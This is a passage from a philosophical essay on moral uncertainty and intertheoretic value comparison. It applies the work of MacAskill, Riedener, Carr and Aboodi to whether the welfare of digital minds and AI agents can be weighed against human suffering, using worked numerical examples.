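In a varied-extension case, two theories agree about what is valuable and disagree only about which beings have it or count. Humans-only and animal-inclusive utilitarianism are such a pair, with an animal again worth half a human. We can add a third theory on which digital minds also count, each worth a tenth of a human, and assume there are 10,000 of them. Both figures are invented, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical.

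| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures | Digital minds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals, 10,000 digital minds | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| *Value of the 100 humans if ranges are equal* | *100* | *20* | *6.7* |

The first four rows hold the value of a human fixed. Someone who moved from the humans-only theory to the most inclusive one would find that the world contains fifteen times as much value as she had thought. If the theories were given equal ranges instead, the same move would cut the value of the 100 humans by more than nine tenths. Each new copy of a program would then lower the value of a human life on the most inclusive theory slightly more. MacAskill and colleagues point out that equalising variance, or any other purely structural feature, leads to the same kind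 of result, because a structural account can't reflect the part that the theories share.

Holding the human value fixed is right only if the theories agree about what is valuable. A person can come to include digital minds for several reasons, and not all of them produce a varied-extension case. She may have given up the view that only the welfare of biological creatures matters, while keeping the same account of welfare. Her old and new theories then differ only in who counts, and a human's agony is equally bad on both. She may instead have learned that certain programs feel pain, which changes her factual beliefs but not her moral theory. Or she may have decided that a being can have a good or bad life without feeling anything, which changes her account of what is good. If felt suffering still matters in its own right on her new account, she is like Clara and can hold its value fixed. If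 unmet preferences have replaced suffering altogether, the two theories may have no content in common, even though a human in agony is badly off on both.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows how these reasons can be mixed together. It argues that some existing AI systems may well have wellbeing and that people should take this possibility seriously. It lists four things people may never know: whether wellbeing requires consciousness, whether hedonism is the right theory of wellbeing, whether the correct form of hedonism involves felt pleasure, and whether AI systems can have felt pleasure. The last is at least partly a question about AI systems, but the other three concern what wellbeing is, so someone who gives credence to every answer is not facing a single varied-extension case. The paper concludes that it would be wrong to lower an AI's wellbeing "without producing an offsetting benefit". Judging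 whether a benefit to a human offsets the loss requires an exchange rate, which may depend on which of the four doubts led one to include the AI.

A definition of digital minds won't provide the rate either. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* identifies them by objectively accessible traits that seem relevant to moral status, and deliberately avoids the harder philosophical questions about value. Two people could accept the same traits and count the same systems but still disagree about what is bad for those systems.

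### A cycle of values

Even among theories that clearly share values, the shared values can give conflicting units. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent with credence ⅓ in each of three theories:

| Theory | What has value | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Pleasure and knowledge | 1 unit of pleasure = 1 unit of knowledge |
| T₂ | Knowledge and beauty | 1 unit of knowledge = 1 unit of beauty |
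| T₃ | Beauty and pleasure | 1 unit of beauty = 2 units of pleasure |

Suppose one theory values a unit of pleasure and a unit of knowledge equally, a second values a unit of knowledge and a unit of beauty equally, and a third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If each value is worth the same in every theory that includes it, then pleasure is worth twice as much as itself. Yet each theory is consistent, and there seems to be nothing irrational about giving some credence to all three.

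The conflict can affect a decision. If the agent sets a unit of pleasure at 1 on both T₁ and T₃, then a unit of knowledge is worth 1 on T₁ and a unit of beauty is worth 2 on T₃. T₂ values these two units equally, so each is worth 1 there if she keeps the value knowledge has on T₁, and 2 if she keeps the value beauty has on T₃. Suppose she has equal credence in the three theories and can produce either five units of pleasure or four of knowledge. The pleasure scores 5 on T₁ and 5 on T₃, for a total of 10. The knowledge scores 4 on T₁ and either 4 or 8 on T₂. If she keeps knowledge fixed, its total is 8 and she should choose the pleasure. If she keeps beauty fixed, its total is 12 and she should choose the knowledge.

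According to MacAskill and colleagues, Tarsney answers that a value is worth the same across theories only when other things are equal. Where the exchange rates differ, the agent needs a belief that explains why pleasure, for example, is worth more on one theory than on another. If she thinks beauty is worth more on T₃ because beauty consists in being enjoyed on that theory, she can adjust its value there and remove the contradiction. If she has no such belief, her credences are irrational.

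MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question. A sceptic about comparisons holds that the agent doesn't need beliefs about how value on one theory compares with value on another, so calling her irrational for lacking them assumes that the sceptic is wrong. They compare the sceptic to someone who doubts that there is an external world. An adequate answer to that doubt should explain how we know we have hands, not just show that the belief that we are brains in vats is equally unjustified.

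The charge shows that shared content doesn't explain why theories are comparable, but it is a weaker objection to using shared content as a practical guide. The cycle leaves only one multiplier unsettled, and that multiplier must be either 1 or 2 if the agent keeps one of the two values fixed. She could treat this as a range, as Simone did, and many of her choices would be the same at both ends. Calling her irrational seems too harsh when she has narrowed the question to a factor of two.

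### Keeping everyday judgments in place

Riedener also doubts that shared values can explain comparisons by themselves. He discusses an example of Tarsney's in which someone who is certain that only pleasure has value can press a button that will either save five people or kill ten. In weighing the risk, she assumes that pleasure is worth the same whichever thing the button does. Tarsney sees no reason to doubt that whatever makes this assumption true also makes pleasure worth the same whether or not beauty has value. But her assumption is easy to explain, because if the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, it can't depend on how someone has wired a button. That explanation doesn't establish how much pleasure would be worth if a different account of value were true.

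Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, proposes what he calls constructivism, an idea he first published in 2019. On this view there is no independent fact about how pleasure on one theory compares with pleasure on another. The correct comparison is whatever a person would arrive at by reasoning well about her own moral uncertainty, guided by norms that apply to beliefs in general. He offers three norms as examples:

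- Simplicity: other things being equal, prefer simpler distributions of credence. A distribution on which pleasure is worth the same on two theories is simpler than one on which it is worth 113.27 times as much on the second.
- Conservatism: when new evidence comes in, prefer less radical changes of belief. Someone who has always believed that only pleasure matters and now finds reason to think that beauty matters too has no reason yet to revise her view of pleasure.
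- Coherence: prefer beliefs that support one another. If she thinks that she missed the value of beauty because she was insensitive to it, that explains a mistake about beauty and not one about pleasure.

Together, he says, they suggest that without an explanation people shouldn't assume they have "systematically and radically misjudged the magnitude of everyday paradigm values".

This is probably the best argument so far for using a human anchor. That human agony is terrible is one of our most familiar moral judgments. Suppose the donor has always been a sentientist and now hears an argument that unfelt preferences count. With k = 1, she can keep her view of human agony and also count a new kind of loss. With k = 0.1, the figure that equal ranges produced, she would have to accept that if the preference-based view is true, she has always thought human agony ten times worse than it is. An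 argument about software preferences gives her no reason to think that. Unlike Sepielli's prototype, this anchor could also be revised if she found out why she had been wrong about agony.

How strongly conservatism supports the anchor depends on how one measures the size of a change in belief, and Riedener leaves that open. One crude measure the donor might use is the sum of her errors about each loss. She used to give an hour of agony a weight of 1 and an agent's cancelled project a weight of 0. On the preference-based view their weights are k and 0.01k, so her total error would be |1 − k| + 0.01k, which is smallest at k = 1. If she counted all 1,000 agents, the total would be |1 − k| + 10k, which is smallest at k = 0. Counting one agent seems right, since she would have made a single mistake about what matters, however many agents there were. If she counted every agent, the correct unit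 would again depend on how many copies of a program somebody had made.

Riedener's harder case involves a duty-based theory fairly close in spirit to Kant's ethics. The only good things are acts that follow moral duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and the only bad things are acts such as killing, stealing and lying. Someone who has long believed that only pleasure matters now finds this theory slightly more plausible. Simplicity suggests matching the theories on acts of kindness, which are good on both. But on the duty-based theory, breaking a promise is much worse than omitting an act of kindness. If a broken promise is, say, 100 times as bad as a kind act is good, then holding the value of kindness fixed means she might have been very badly wrong about promises. To follow conservatism, she would shrink the whole duty-based scale, so that she is less wrong about promises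 and a little wrong about kindness. On the crude measure, the error would be |1 − k| + 100k, where k is now the value of a kind act on the duty-based theory. This is smallest when k is zero, which gives the theory no weight at all. That can't be right, so conservatism must be limited somehow. Riedener says that its implications may have to be balanced against those of simplicity, but doesn't say how much each should count.

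Coherence could change the unit in either direction, depending on how she explains her past mistake. She might believe she noticed all along that harming people is wrong, but took this for a constraint on action rather than something bad in itself. That suggests she underestimated how bad harm is and was right about kindness. Or she might believe she idolized kindness because she received little of it as a child. In that case she overestimated kindness, and its value on the duty-based theory is lower than she had thought. Two people unsure between the same two theories could therefore reasonably use different units because they have different life stories, which Riedener accepts.

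Some agency-based views resemble the duty-based theory more than they do Clara's pluralism. On one such view, overriding a being's decisions might be far worse than any amount of pain. Someone who held human agony fixed between sentientism and this view would have to accept that she may have been enormously wrong about autonomy. If she shrank the scale instead, she would give up her anchor. Conservatism supports the anchor most clearly where the new theory adds losses that are individually smaller than the familiar ones, and much less where it ranks something unfamiliar above them. Riedener expects some comparisons to be only rough. He thinks it can be reasonable to hold that, if the duty-based theory is true, breaking a promise is worse than some number of hangnails and less bad than some larger number, with no exact figure in between.

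### When the larger theory always wins

Holding a human's value fixed can lead to the swamping that Makins described, because the theory on which more beings count can determine the choice even if it is very unlikely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone unsure whether only people alive now matter or future people matter too. About 7 billion people were alive when they wrote, and they estimate that 10 to 20 trillion more can be expected if humanity has a one in ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammalian species. If the choice is between benefiting everyone alive and giving the same benefit to each future person, a credence of about 0.07 per cent in the theory that counts future people is enough to favour benefiting them.

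Brian Hedden used this swamping effect to argue against comparing theories at all. In his example, a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at one unit, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion and the average falls by half a unit. If one unit of total happiness is set equal to one unit of average happiness, the policy is best unless the agent's credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden thought this was crazy. He also thought no other choice of unit would help, since the average view would then swamp the total view for smaller increases in population.

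MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case from the 1940s. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear blast might ignite the atmosphere through a self-sustaining reaction among nitrogen nuclei, destroying the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this hypothesis dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. With an invented chance of one in a million and 2 billion lives at risk, the expected loss would have been 2,000 lives. That dominance is no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller's hypothesis were true. If more is at stake on one hypothesis than on another, the calculation should reflect that, and the same should hold for moral theories. The remaining discomfort comes from gambling on tiny chances of enormous value, which is a problem for decision theory generally.

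The reply does show that swamping can't refute a unit. If the donor has good reason to think that agony is equally bad on her two views, she can't drop that belief just because she dislikes the result. But Teller's case doesn't give her that reason. A life lost to a burning atmosphere is plainly worth as much as a life lost in any other way, so the physicists already had a common unit, whereas the donor has to defend hers.

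The physicists could also reduce the probability by calculating, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the moral status of AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* describes uncertainty about AI wellbeing as potentially permanent and recommends extreme caution. The donor may therefore keep a credence of a few per cent in the preference-based view for the rest of her life. At k = 1, that credence is enough to make her help 100,000 agents but not 1,000.

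## Is there one scale of value that all theories use?

On Riedener's constructivism, the comparison between two theories depends on each person's reasoning about her own uncertainty, whereas on a universal scale account it is a fact she could be wrong about. The account holds that there is one scale of value, independent of any theory, and that every theory assigns its options positions on it. An hour of human agony would then have one definite badness if the sentientist view is true and another if the preference-based view is true, and the donor's k would be the second divided by the first.

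The main argument for such a scale comes from pairs of theories that seem to differ only in how much is at stake.

### Amplified theories

The chapter *Intertheoretic Comparisons of Choice-Worthiness* (2020), from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*, gives a definition. Two theories have the same interval-scale structure if there is a number m greater than zero and a number c such that, for every option A,

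CW₂(A) = m × CW₁(A) + c

A theory T₂ is an amplified version of a theory T₁ if they have the same structure and the difference in choiceworthiness between any two options is greater on T₂ than on T₁. Suppose three options score 0, 1 and 5 on T₁ and 0, 2 and 10 on T₂. On both theories, the gap between the second and third options is four times the gap between the first and second, but each gap is twice as large on T₂.

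The formula alone can't show that more is at stake on T₂. Doubling all of T₁'s scores leaves the theory unchanged, so the two sets of scores could describe the same theory in different units. The second condition rules this out, but it makes sense only if a difference on one theory can really be larger than a difference on another. The case for amplified theories therefore depends on examples.

In the main example, Sophie is wondering about strangers rather than chickens. She starts out as a utilitarian who thinks her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her family and friends. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally. She could get there by deciding that relationships add no value, so that strangers matter as much as she had thought and her family matters less. MacAskill and colleagues call this theory Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she could decide to regard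 everyone as her kin, so that her family matters as much as before and strangers matter more. They call this theory kinship utilitarianism. The two theories rank every option and gamble identically, but if a friend used to count ten times as much as a stranger, ten times as much is at stake under kinship utilitarianism.

Someone might object that these are two names for one theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the theories differ in several other ways:

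- On the Benthamite theory, saving a life is good because it adds welfare. On the kinship theory, it is also good because of the rescuer's relationship to the person saved.
- Each shares a different part with Sophie's old theory. The Benthamite theory keeps its view of strangers, and the kinship theory keeps its view of family.
- Disappointment would be a fitting response to the Benthamite theory, since people she loves matter less than she believed. A sense of wonder and connection might fit the kinship theory better.
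- She may have reason to find one more plausible. She might find it abhorrent to downgrade her family, or find it metaphysically spooky that relationships could add value to anyone's welfare.

The first difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reasons for an act may together be no stronger than a single strong one. The third is more persuasive, because if there were only one theory here, Sophie's disappointment would rest on a misunderstanding of words.

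The difference also affects what she should do. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has credence 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a theory on which she must keep her promises. Breaking a promise would spare a stranger a week of illness. The broken promise counts as −1 on the second theory, and sparing the stranger counts as 1 on the Benthamite version of utilitarianism and 10 on the kinship version. Weighted by her credences, breaking the promise loses 0.8 and gains 0.2 on the Benthamite version or 2 on the kinship version. If she maximizes expected value, she should keep the promise on the Benthamite version and break it on the kinship version.

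Structural accounts can't allow one theory to assign more value overall than another with the same structure, since they always give both the same unit. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. It seems natural to say that he believes in less and less value until he believes in none. But if a structural rule keeps the stakes constant, he must value the remaining things more each time he stops valuing something. The total would stay the same until the last step and then drop to zero.

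Thomas, who came to value human and animal welfare equally, might have done so by valuing human welfare less or animal welfare more. The same question arises for digital minds. Suppose a woman thinks a human's cancelled project is 100 times as bad as an AI agent's, because she believes both have preferences but only the human is conscious. She later decides that the two losses are equally bad. On her original scale, where the agent's loss counted as 1, each loss now counts as 1 if she has concluded that consciousness adds nothing, or 100 if she has concluded that the agent is conscious in the sense that matters.

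Suppose she is evenly split between her old theory and her new one and must choose between saving one human's project and saving 40 agents' projects. On the old theory, the human's project is worth 100 and the agents' projects are worth 40 in total. If consciousness adds nothing, the human's project is worth 1 on the new theory and the agents' projects are still worth 40. The human's average is then 50.5 and the agents' is 40, so she should help the human. If the agents are conscious, the human's project is still worth 100 on the new theory, but the agents' projects are worth 4,000. The human's average is then 100 and the agents' is 2,020, so she should help the agents. Someone who always held the human's value fixed would have to treat every such change of mind as a discovery about the agents, even when it was really a discovery about consciousness.

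A similar ambiguity affects an old argument about human dignity. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel have argued that utilitarianism is implausible because it includes no rights, and humans without rights would lack a kind of dignity. MacAskill and colleagues reply that utilitarianism has two versions. In one, nobody has rights. In the other, people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. Both versions rank acts in the same way, but humans have this kind of dignity only in the second.

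### Reading the scale off decisions or blame

If amplified theories are possible, something must make one theory's stakes larger than another's. Ross suggested that the difference comes from facts about which choices are appropriate under moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in T₁, which favours A, and 0.9 in T₂, which favours B. If it is appropriate for her to choose A, then the difference between the options must be at least nine times as large on T₁ as on T₂, since otherwise B would have the higher expected choiceworthiness.

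MacAskill and colleagues think this gets the order of explanation backwards. Their example is Kate, who has credence 0.8 in common-sense views about spending money and 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to people in extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to give, but that is because we can already see that much more is at stake on Singer's view.

For the donor, the proposal would also be circular. She could conclude that k is greater than 1/6 if she already knew that she ought to help the agents, but she wanted k in order to find out whom to help. When someone is sure what to do, her judgment can still be evidence about how theories compare, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection without causing it.

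Sepielli suggested using blame to compare differences in value across theories. As MacAskill and colleagues read his first version, a difference on one theory equals a difference on another if the agent would be equally disposed to blame someone for choosing the worse option in each case. This makes the comparison depend on the agent's temperament, which has no bearing on how bad an option is. A donor might feel no urge to blame anyone for cancelling a program's projects because she dislikes blaming people, or because she would be too depressed to blame anyone if such a demanding theory were true.

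Measuring an act's wrongness by the blame a person *ought* to feel, rather than the blame she would feel, doesn't help, because a utilitarian decides whether to blame by the effects of blaming, and these may not match how wrong the act was. MacAskill and colleagues think the best version uses the degree of blame that would be fitting, but they argue that it can't explain where a scale with measurable intervals would come from. Within a single theory, the intervals come from comparing options with gambles. Across theories, one would have to say that a person is as blameworthy for choosing A with T₁ certainly true as for choosing an even chance of B or C with T₂ true. But no moral theory has an objective chance of one half of being true. If the half is a degree of belief, the proposal becomes very similar to Ross's.

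Riedener discusses a related idea, which he traces to Ross, that a theory includes claims about how disappointed one should be by a bad choice. There could then be a Keyed Up pleasure theory, on which causing someone a hangnail warrants extreme disappointment, and a Calmed Down one, on which causing masses of people to be tortured warrants only mild disappointment. He notes that if there are enough outcomes, ordering value differences by size suffices for an interval scale. If getting B instead of A warrants as much disappointment as getting C instead of B, then the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B, and we can measure larger gaps by counting more equal steps.

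Fitting attitudes might give us intervals of value without any gambles, but they still seem to be the wrong foundation. Torture warrants horror because it is terrible for the victim, and it would be odd to reverse that explanation.

### Choiceworthiness as a quantity like mass

MacAskill and colleagues base their own universal scale on a debate about physical quantities such as mass. The debate is about what makes it true that a 4 kg object is twice as massive as a 2 kg object. Comparativists think the relations between objects are basic. One object is more massive than another if it outweighs it on a balance, and two objects together are as massive as a third if they balance it. Given a few axioms, we can use these relations to assign numbers to objects, and only the choice of unit is arbitrary. Absolutists think each object has a mass of its own, and that the relations follow from these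 masses.

The philosopher Brent Mundy worked out an absolutist account in 1987, in which the basic relations hold between masses themselves, and a mass can exist as a property even if no object has it. One advantage of this account is that it allows for a universe with only finitely many objects. The standard comparativist construction assumes that for any two objects there is a third with exactly their combined mass. This would be false in such a universe, but its objects would surely still have masses.

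A more important difference between comparativism and absolutism concerns a world exactly like ours except that everything in it is twice as massive. The mass relations between objects are the same in both worlds, so according to comparativism they are the same world, whereas according to absolutism they differ because their objects have different masses.

Similarly, suppose T₂ is an amplified version of T₁, with the same structure but with every difference twice as large. If choiceworthiness consists only of relations between options, nothing distinguishes T₂ from T₁, as the sceptics assumed in their arbitrary-unit argument. MacAskill and colleagues propose instead that each option has its own amount of choiceworthiness. These amounts exist necessarily, like Mundy's masses, so the same amounts are available whichever moral theory is true. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*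 explains the idea with electric charge. The choice between coulombs and faradays is arbitrary, but the amount of charge doesn't depend on it.

The account works in three steps. First, we take a world in which T₁ is true and consider how much choiceworthiness A and B have there, and so how far apart they are. Second, we do the same for C and D in a world in which T₂ is true. Third, we compare the two distances, which are amounts of the same quantity. The statement

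CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(C) − CW₂(D)

is true if the distances are equal. At most one of the worlds can be the actual one, so they are possible only in the sense that, for all the agent knows, things might be that way.

In the donor's case, sparing the person is better than spending nothing by some amount if the sentientist view is true, and by some amount if the preference-based view is true. Those two amounts determine k. This explanation doesn't require the two views to agree about agony or to have any content in common.

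MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that absolutism about choiceworthiness isn't ad hoc. It makes sense of other comparisons, such as that something could have been better, is better than it used to be, or is better than people thought. It explains how amplified theories are possible. And although some philosophers reject absolutism about mass to avoid believing in abstract properties, that would be a strange reason for someone who already believes in moral facts to reject absolutism about choiceworthiness.

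The second reason matters most. A comparativist can explain why a town is better now than it used to be by relating the town now to the town then, without giving either an absolute amount of value. The difference between Sophie's two theories is much harder to explain this way, because the options stand in the same relations to one another on both.

### Finding a theory's place on the scale

Even if the scale exists, people still have to find out where a theory lies on it. MacAskill and colleagues call their answer deflationary. On their view, for any theory and any positive number, there is another theory with the same structure whose stakes are multiplied by that number, so "utilitarianism" names an infinite family of theories. Asking how utilitarianism compares with a theory of rights means asking which members of each family deserve the most credence. They think we should answer this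 roughly as we answer other moral questions, using judgments about cases and theoretical arguments.

Considering a particular case can help us choose between versions of a theory that rank every option in the same way. On one version of prioritarianism, an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth about as much as it is on utilitarianism. On another, it is worth a million times as much, which is clearly less plausible. Theoretical arguments can also favour one version. Sophie should lean towards the Benthamite version if she became impartial because impartial utilitarianism is simpler, and towards the kinship version if she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she is related to some people and not others.

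On this account, a paradigm case such as a human in agony is evidence about k. It is hard to believe a preference-based view on which an hour of agony is a million times worse than the donor has always thought, or one on which it barely matters. The case therefore supports values of k near 1, without making k = 1 true by definition. The donor can still ask whether agony is worse on one view than on the other, just as physicists can check the mass of the Paris cylinder now that it no longer defines the kilogram.

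A donor who uses paradigm cases as evidence also doesn't have to choose just one. The donor with credence 0.95 in the sentientist view can count both the one-hour case (k = 1) and the ten-hour case (k = 2.5). If she finds them equally convincing, her expected k is 1.75, so the person's option scores about 1.04 and the agents' option 0.88. Another donor might find the ten-hour case more convincing, but she could give reasons for this.

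### Expected values of k

Suppose the original donor splits her 0.4 credence in the preference-based view among three versions of it, giving half to the version where k = 0.1, two fifths to the one where k = 1, and a tenth to the one where k = 10. These figures are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Spare the person | Protect the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentientist view | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Preference-based view, k = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 |
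| Preference-based view, k = 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 10 |
| Preference-based view, k = 10 | 0.04 | 10 | 100 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **1.18** | **5.8** |

Her expected k is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45, and putting 1.45 into the original formulas, 0.6 + 0.4k and 4k, gives the same totals. The totals match because both formulas are linear in k, so only its average matters.

The average can be very different from the most likely value. The version with k = 10 has a credence of only 0.04 but provides 4 of the agents' 5.8 points. If she gave nine tenths of her preference-based credence to k = 0.1 and a tenth to k = 1, her expected k would be 0.19, just above the threshold of 1/6, and the agents would win by 0.76 to 0.68. Some ways of spreading credence give no finite average. If she gave a half to k = 1, a quarter to k = 2, an eighth to k = 4 and so on, each version would add 0.5,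 so the sum would grow without limit. MacAskill and colleagues would probably leave this problem, like the worry about gambling on tiny chances, to decision theory. But allowing infinitely many amplifications makes the problem easy to run into.

The table also assumes that an hour of agony scores 1 if the sentientist view is true. On a universal scale, sentientism comes in different amplifications too. Suppose the donor thinks the hour is equally likely to score 1 or 19 on that view, for an average of 10. The person's total is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.45 = 6.58, and the agents' total is still 5.8, so she should spare the person. The comparison depends on the average badness of agony on the preference-based view divided by its average badness on the sentientist view, which is 1.45 / 10 = 0.145. Considering amplified versions of only the unfamiliar view would therefore bias her towards it.

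She also can't pick these credences to suit herself. Riedener considers a subjectivist view, which he attributes to Amelia Hicks, on which the relative weight of two theories depends entirely on the person deciding. He objects that, under this view, someone with a little credence in the Nietzschean theory that he is an Übermensch, and that it is best for him to do as he pleases, could give that theory enough weight to act on it, and nobody would have grounds to criticise him.

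MacAskill and colleagues also use split credences in a harder case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is wrong however much good it does. If the two theories agree on the value of saving a life, the lie is infinitely bad on the second theory, and Doug must not lie, however small his credence in that theory. But the theories might instead agree on how bad a lie is. Saving a life would then have only infinitesimal value on the second theory, enough to break ties, while under utilitarianism saving the ten lives would matter vastly more than the lie.

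MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more plausible but aren't certain of it, so they suggest that Doug divide his credence between two versions of utilitarianism. Each option gets a pair of scores, and the second matters only if the first is tied. The first score for lying to save the ten is 99 on the version that agrees about lies, −1 on the theory that forbids lying, and 0 on the other version of utilitarianism. Doug should therefore lie if his credence in the version that agrees about lies is more than 1/99 of his credence in the theory that forbids lying.

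Someone with a small credence that deleting an AI agent is always wrong could reason in the same way. If she assumes that the theories agree about how bad human agony is, her small credence rules out every deletion, even one that would spare a thousand people hours of agony. If she also gives some credence to a comparison on which the theories agree instead about how bad deletion is, she may delete the agent. MacAskill and colleagues admit that pairs of scores may not fit their universal scale, which has only one dimension. Doug's solution would then require choiceworthiness to have more than one dimension.

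### Where does the scale come from?

The analogy with mass doesn't explain what the amounts of choiceworthiness are or why there should be any. If kinship utilitarianism and Benthamite utilitarianism recommend the same act in every situation, we can fairly ask what could make one of them true and the other false. MacAskill and colleagues can point to the different reasons behind the two theories, but those reasons explain only why one might be more demanding than the other, not why both belong on a common scale. They treat the amounts as basic, as an absolutist treats masses. But masses have effects that let us compare two objects on a balance, and we have no similar way to compare an hour of agony under sentientism with an hour of agony under the preference-based view.

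Riedener raises a related worry about Tarsney's claim that pleasure would be worth the same if beauty also had value. If only pleasure has value, why should there be a fact about how much beauty would be worth if it had value too? The same question applies to a universal scale. If sentientism is true, unfelt preferences have no moral weight, yet the scale requires a fact about how much weight they would have if they had any.

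In his thesis, MacAskill accepts part of a similar objection. An absolutist about mass only has to claim that masses exist in every world that really could have existed, but an absolutist about choiceworthiness has to claim that amounts of choiceworthiness exist in every world that might be actual for all we know, including worlds where false moral theories are true. He agrees that nobody should be certain of that claim. He advises the donor to "divide and conquer" by putting most of her credence in absolutism and comparing theories on that assumption. She would keep some credence in comparativism, on which he thinks different theories are probably incomparable, and use equal variance there.

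Under equal variance, the donor's k is about 0.105. As a rough way to combine the two approaches, suppose that k is 1 if absolutism is true and 0.105 if it isn't. If her credence in absolutism is 70 per cent, her expected k is about 0.73. Any credence above about 7 per cent would put her expected k over 1/6, so she can doubt that the scale exists and still act as she would if she were sure it did.

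The larger difficulty for her concerns metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Tarsney pointed out that even if absolute amounts of choiceworthiness exist, the theories a person considers may not all be about them. MacAskill and colleagues mention a possible reply from reference magnetism, the idea that words tend to refer to the most natural properties in the area, whatever speakers believe about them. On this reply, a theory about anything other than those amounts would not be a theory of choiceworthiness. They think this is too strong, since people with different metaethical views still seem to make coherent moral claims. They prefer to limit their account to people who accept absolutism, and they concede that theories that depend on comparativism may be incomparable with theories that depend on absolutism.

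This concession matters for anyone who accepts sentientism if moral realism is true and the preference-based view if it is false. The scale would cover their credence in sentientism but might not cover their credence in the preference-based view.

Tarsney also asked about two people whose credences match except that every theory the first considers is an amplified version of the one the second considers. There seem to be infinitely many such sets of credences, and whichever one a person has is almost bound to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a weaker form of reference magnetism, on which the amounts of choiceworthiness that options actually have determine which set a person has. The reply is hard to assess, but the donor can ignore the problem when she decides. She needs to know only the ratio between her two views, not where either lies on the scale. Multiplying every score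 in her table by ten multiplies both totals by ten and leaves the better option unchanged.

### Dropping the theories

Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed a way to avoid comparing theories altogether. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), she suggests that a person should spread her credence over hypotheses about how valuable her options really are. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which favours this approach, gives the formula

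EC(A) = Σ cr(u(A) = λ) × λ

Here λ stands for each value that option A might have, cr is the person's credence, and u is the true measure of moral choiceworthiness, whatever that turns out to be. Someone can estimate tomorrow's temperature with the same kind of sum. She assigns credences to 14, 15 and 16 degrees and takes the weighted average, without comparing different forecasters' thermometers.

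The donor might be certain that sparing the person is worth 1, and give credence 0.6 to the hypothesis that protecting the agents is worth 0 and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is worth 10. The expected values are 1 and 4, as they were when k was 1. Although no theories appear in this calculation, assigning the person a value of 1 on both hypotheses amounts to setting k to 1. She could instead have given credence 0.4 to the hypothesis that sparing the person is worth 0.1 and protecting the agents is worth 1, which is equivalent to setting k to 0.1.

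In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) accepts that Carr's formula works once a person has credences that share a unit, and asks how she could be justified in having them. He imagines Extani*, who is unsure whether he may eat fish because he can't decide between Peter Singer and W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher than the Ross who proposed a universal scale. Extani* doesn't think about their theories as such. He finds a blog on which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of a function F₁, and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends maximising the expected value of F₂. He could split his credence between the two functions and average them, but he has no reason to think F₁ and F₂ use the same unit, so he would be no better off than someone averaging two theories. Aboodi thinks this is typical when people's doubts come from trusting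 experts or disagreeing with their peers.

Aboodi also describes a case in which the credences could be justified. Inti's own intuitions conflict. Animal suffering seems negligible to her next to human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is a kind of speciesism. Assuming first that the intuition is sound, she rates eating the fish at 1, a neutral act at 0 and going without at −1. She then assumes that it is mistaken and rates the options again in the same unit. Her evidence supports treating the frustration of going without as equally bad on both assumptions, so that stays at −1, but eating the fish falls to −6. With equal credence in each assumption, going without has an expected value of −1 and eating the fish has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, so she does not eat it.

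Aboodi argues that the comparison is justified because Inti built both hypotheses from her own judgments, using one unit. Her answer also holds if the comparison is somewhat off. If every value on the second hypothesis were multiplied by the same number, she should still leave the fish as long as that number was above 0.4.

If Inti called her two hypotheses theories, the comparison between them would be just as justified. Aboodi therefore suspects that Carr's method may be usable only by people who could already have compared theories directly, which would make it less useful. He still credits Carr with recognizing that every defender of expected value has to arrive at justified credences over functions with a common unit.

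A donor who takes the preference-based view from one philosopher and sentientism from another is in much the same position as Extani*. If her doubts come from her own conflicting reactions, she can imagine an hour of agony and ask how bad the cancelled projects would be compared with it if unfelt preferences counted. Inti's evidence supported keeping her frustration at −1 on both assumptions. The donor needs similar evidence that agony is equally bad whether feelings or preferences are what matter.

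## Do the rival views agree on how bad a human's suffering is?

The donor's starting evidence is that the sentientist, agency-based and preference-based views all condemn human agony. This shows only that they all consider agony bad, and a common unit depends on how bad they consider it. If three inspectors condemned the same building, one for its wiring, one for its foundations and one for its roof, we wouldn't conclude that they all thought it equally dangerous.

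### Three reasons to condemn agony

When a woman has a kidney stone, sentientists can call her condition bad because she is in terrible pain, preference theorists because she desperately wants the pain to stop, and some agency theorists because she can't follow a conversation or plan her week.

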